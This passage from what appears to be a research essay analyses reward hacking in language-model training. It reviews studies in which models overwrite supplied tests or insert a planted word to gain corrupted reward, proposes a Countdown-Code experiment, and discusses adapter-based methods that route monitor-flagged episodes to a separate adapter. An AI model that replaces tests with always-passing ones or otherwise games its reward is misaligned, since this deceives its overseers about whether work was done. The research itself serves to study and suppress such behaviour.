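In none of the studies discussed here did corrupted and ordinary reward both reinforce the same behavior. In Nautiyal's study, the planted word earned reward only through the bonus. In Countdown-Code, honest work earned reward, but a response counted as a hack only if it had failed to do that work. Ward and colleagues' model could earn both kinds of reward in one answer, but using "indeed" did not increase its ordinary reward.

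Wong and colleagues came closest to showing that ordinary reward can select for the behavior. In some of their runs, overwriting the tests persisted even though plain hacks were screened out. But those responses also contained correct solutions, which would have earned the reward without the overwriting, so the evidence isn't clear.

Researchers could adapt Countdown-Code to fill this gap. In some problems, the supplied test could be faulty, and the model could earn ordinary reward from a separate check by repairing it. In others, the test would work, and the model could earn corrupted reward by replacing it with one that always passes. Editing the test would then earn both kinds of reward for different reasons, as B does in the illustration. Researchers could train the same starting model with both kinds of reward, with each one alone and with neither, and record how often it edits the test.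 They would also need to check that the model hadn't learned to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

Ward and colleagues add two sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Episodes that the monitor flags change only one adapter, and all other episodes can change both. After training, the researchers switch off the adapter that learned from the flagged episodes. In Countdown-Code, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts with both adapters on, and in almost none with that one off.

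A stricter version could send every update from corrupted reward to one adapter and every update from ordinary reward to the other. Switching off one adapter would then remove what its source had actually contributed and leave the other source's contribution unchanged. In the illustration, this is the same calculation that Halpern's definition uses in the detailed model, so this method, unlike retraining, would distinguish the three histories.

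The calculation is exact in the illustration because the two contributions add up to the final $\theta$. In a large network, each adapter learns while the other is active, so switching one off may disrupt the other for reasons unrelated to the source of the reward. The stricter version would also require a correct label for every episode, whereas Ward and colleagues designed their method for monitors that make mistakes. They propose several reasons why the method suppresses hacks that the monitor never flagged, but they don't establish how much of the learning from those hacks ends up in each adapter.
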